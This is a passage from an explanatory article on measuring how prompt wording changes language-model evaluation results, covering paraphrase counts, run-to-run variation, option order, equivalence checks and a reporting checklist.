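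Increasing the number of tasks from 200 to 10,000 per version would reduce the standard error only to 11.3 points. Using eight wordings per version with the original 200 tasks would reduce it to 6.2 points, giving an interval of 8 to 32 points. The interval should be slightly wider than this, because eight wordings give only a rough estimate of s.

Kishore (2026), in *How many prompts, models, and runs?*, recommends six to ten checked paraphrases. In Kishore's simulation of models grading students' writing, using four prompts once each raised a reliability score (where 1 is perfect) from 0.74 to 0.84, while using one prompt five times raised it only to 0.78. Kishore chose the amounts of variation in the simulation, so these results illustrate the method but don't show how real models vary.

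Nobody knows how to recognise a single dependable wording, although finding one would take less work than testing several. *Prompt Lottery in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) examined 50 prompts for models that grade other models' answers. None of six features, including length, sentence structure and choice of verb, reliably predicted how well the graders agreed.

Wording doesn't always matter this much. Messing found that average accuracy on the academic test MMLU ranged only from 83.9 to 85.3 percent across four prompts, and that wording explained less than 3 percent of the variance in the estimate. Wording may have less effect on questions with definite answers than on questions about the model itself. A small pilot with several wordings would show whether an evaluator needs more.

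Trying many wordings also makes it easy to report only the one with the most striking result. Messing cites research by Baumann and colleagues on models that label text, in which deliberately choosing the model and prompt could reverse the direction of 68 percent of the significant effects. Evaluators can guard against this by choosing the wordings and the main comparison before testing and reporting every result.

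### Ruling out other explanations

The standard error for the 20-point difference already includes random variation between runs, but this variation complicates the count of changed answers. In the paired example, some of the 60 changes might have occurred even if the evaluator had asked the same version twice. The evaluator can estimate how many by repeating each version unchanged. If about 20 answers change each time, random variation would account for about 20 of the 60 changes.

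Repeating a prompt matters more for some measurements than for others. In *Within-Model vs Between-Prompt Variability in Large Language Models for Creative Tasks*, Haase, Gonnermann-Müller and colleagues (2026) asked 12 models for uses of a plastic bottle, with ten prompts and 100 runs of each. The prompt accounted for 36 percent of the variation in originality, and differences between runs of the same prompt accounted for 11 percent. For the number of ideas, the prompt accounted for 4 percent and differences between runs for 34 percent. Some of the prompts gave an example or assigned a creative persona, so the 36 percent is not purely an effect of wording.

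Option order is easier to control. Half the balanced questions should ask whether the model would "find the bug or miss it", and the other half whether it would "miss the bug or find it". If the answers have labels such as A and B, the evaluator should swap those too. When Kang tested whether the model's answers fit a mathematical pattern found in people's responses to question order, swapping the letters changed the verdict for four of the 13 pairs with lettered answers.

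Ruling out a real change of meaning takes more judgement. Two versions of a question can be treated as equivalent if they have the same correct answer whatever happens when the model attempts the task. "Would you find the bug?" and "Would you find the bug without running the program?" are not equivalent, because a model might find the bug only by running the program. Kishore calls a paraphrase that changes what is being measured "a different instrument", and suggests having two experts confirm that the wordings are equivalent. Near-identical paraphrases are also a problem, because they make wording seem to matter less than it does.

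Faghih and colleagues automated much of this checking. A model wrote the paraphrases, and a filter removed those that shared at least 80 percent of their words with the original. Another model prompt and a separate classifier then checked that the meaning was the same. When people checked about 1,250 pairs, agreement was 92 to 98 percent, depending on the dataset. A check for matching meaning would reject the negative version of a capability question, because that version deliberately reverses the statement. Human readers could instead read an invented result, such as "the model missed the bug", and say which answer to each version would have been correct.

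If a version of the question adds a hint, a role or a tool, the evaluator should also run the model's attempts at the task with that addition. If the success rate changes too, the change in claims isn't purely a wording effect.

### What to report

A report on wording effects should make clear whether its conclusion covers only the tasks and wordings tested or also others like them. According to Executive Gov, *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026), published by the US standards agency NIST, similarly distinguishes accuracy on a fixed set of questions from accuracy on a broader population of similar ones. In a notice about its draft guidance, *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, NIST wrote that consistent practices for evaluating AI "are only beginning to emerge".

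The following checklist is short enough for a small study.

| Report | Evidence that it matters |
|---|---|
| Every wording, and how the evaluator checked its meaning | Strong for factual answers: rates differed widely across Dutta and colleagues' templates |
| Tasks, tools and definition of success | None needed: without them, nobody can tell whether a claim is true |
| Whether claims and attempts were separate | Direct but narrow: the fall in accuracy in *I Don't Miss You, but I Do*, on one kind of problem |
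| Order and labels of the options | Limited: Kang tested one small model |
| Number of repeats, and how often answers changed | Good, but from creative tasks: Haase and colleagues |
| Uncertainty over tasks and over wordings | Strong for tasks, from statistical theory and Miller's reading-test figures; mixed for wordings, which mattered little in Messing's MMLU results |
| Counts of all four outcomes, not just averages | Good for factual and mathematical answers: Faghih and colleagues |
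| Answers that nobody could score | Limited: in one of Dutta and colleagues' checks, 19 of 60 plain answers from Qwen were ungradable |
| Exact model version, date and settings | Limited but striking: on the same 46 cases, Llama gave 7 correct answers in one of Dutta and colleagues' runs and 16 in a later one |
| Which comparisons the evaluator planned in advance | Good for text labelling: the research by Baumann and colleagues |

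The two Llama runs differed in technical details such as the random seeds and the order of fields in the requested output, and the researchers could not tell which differences mattered. An evaluator who saves the complete requests and raw answers can at least check for such differences later.
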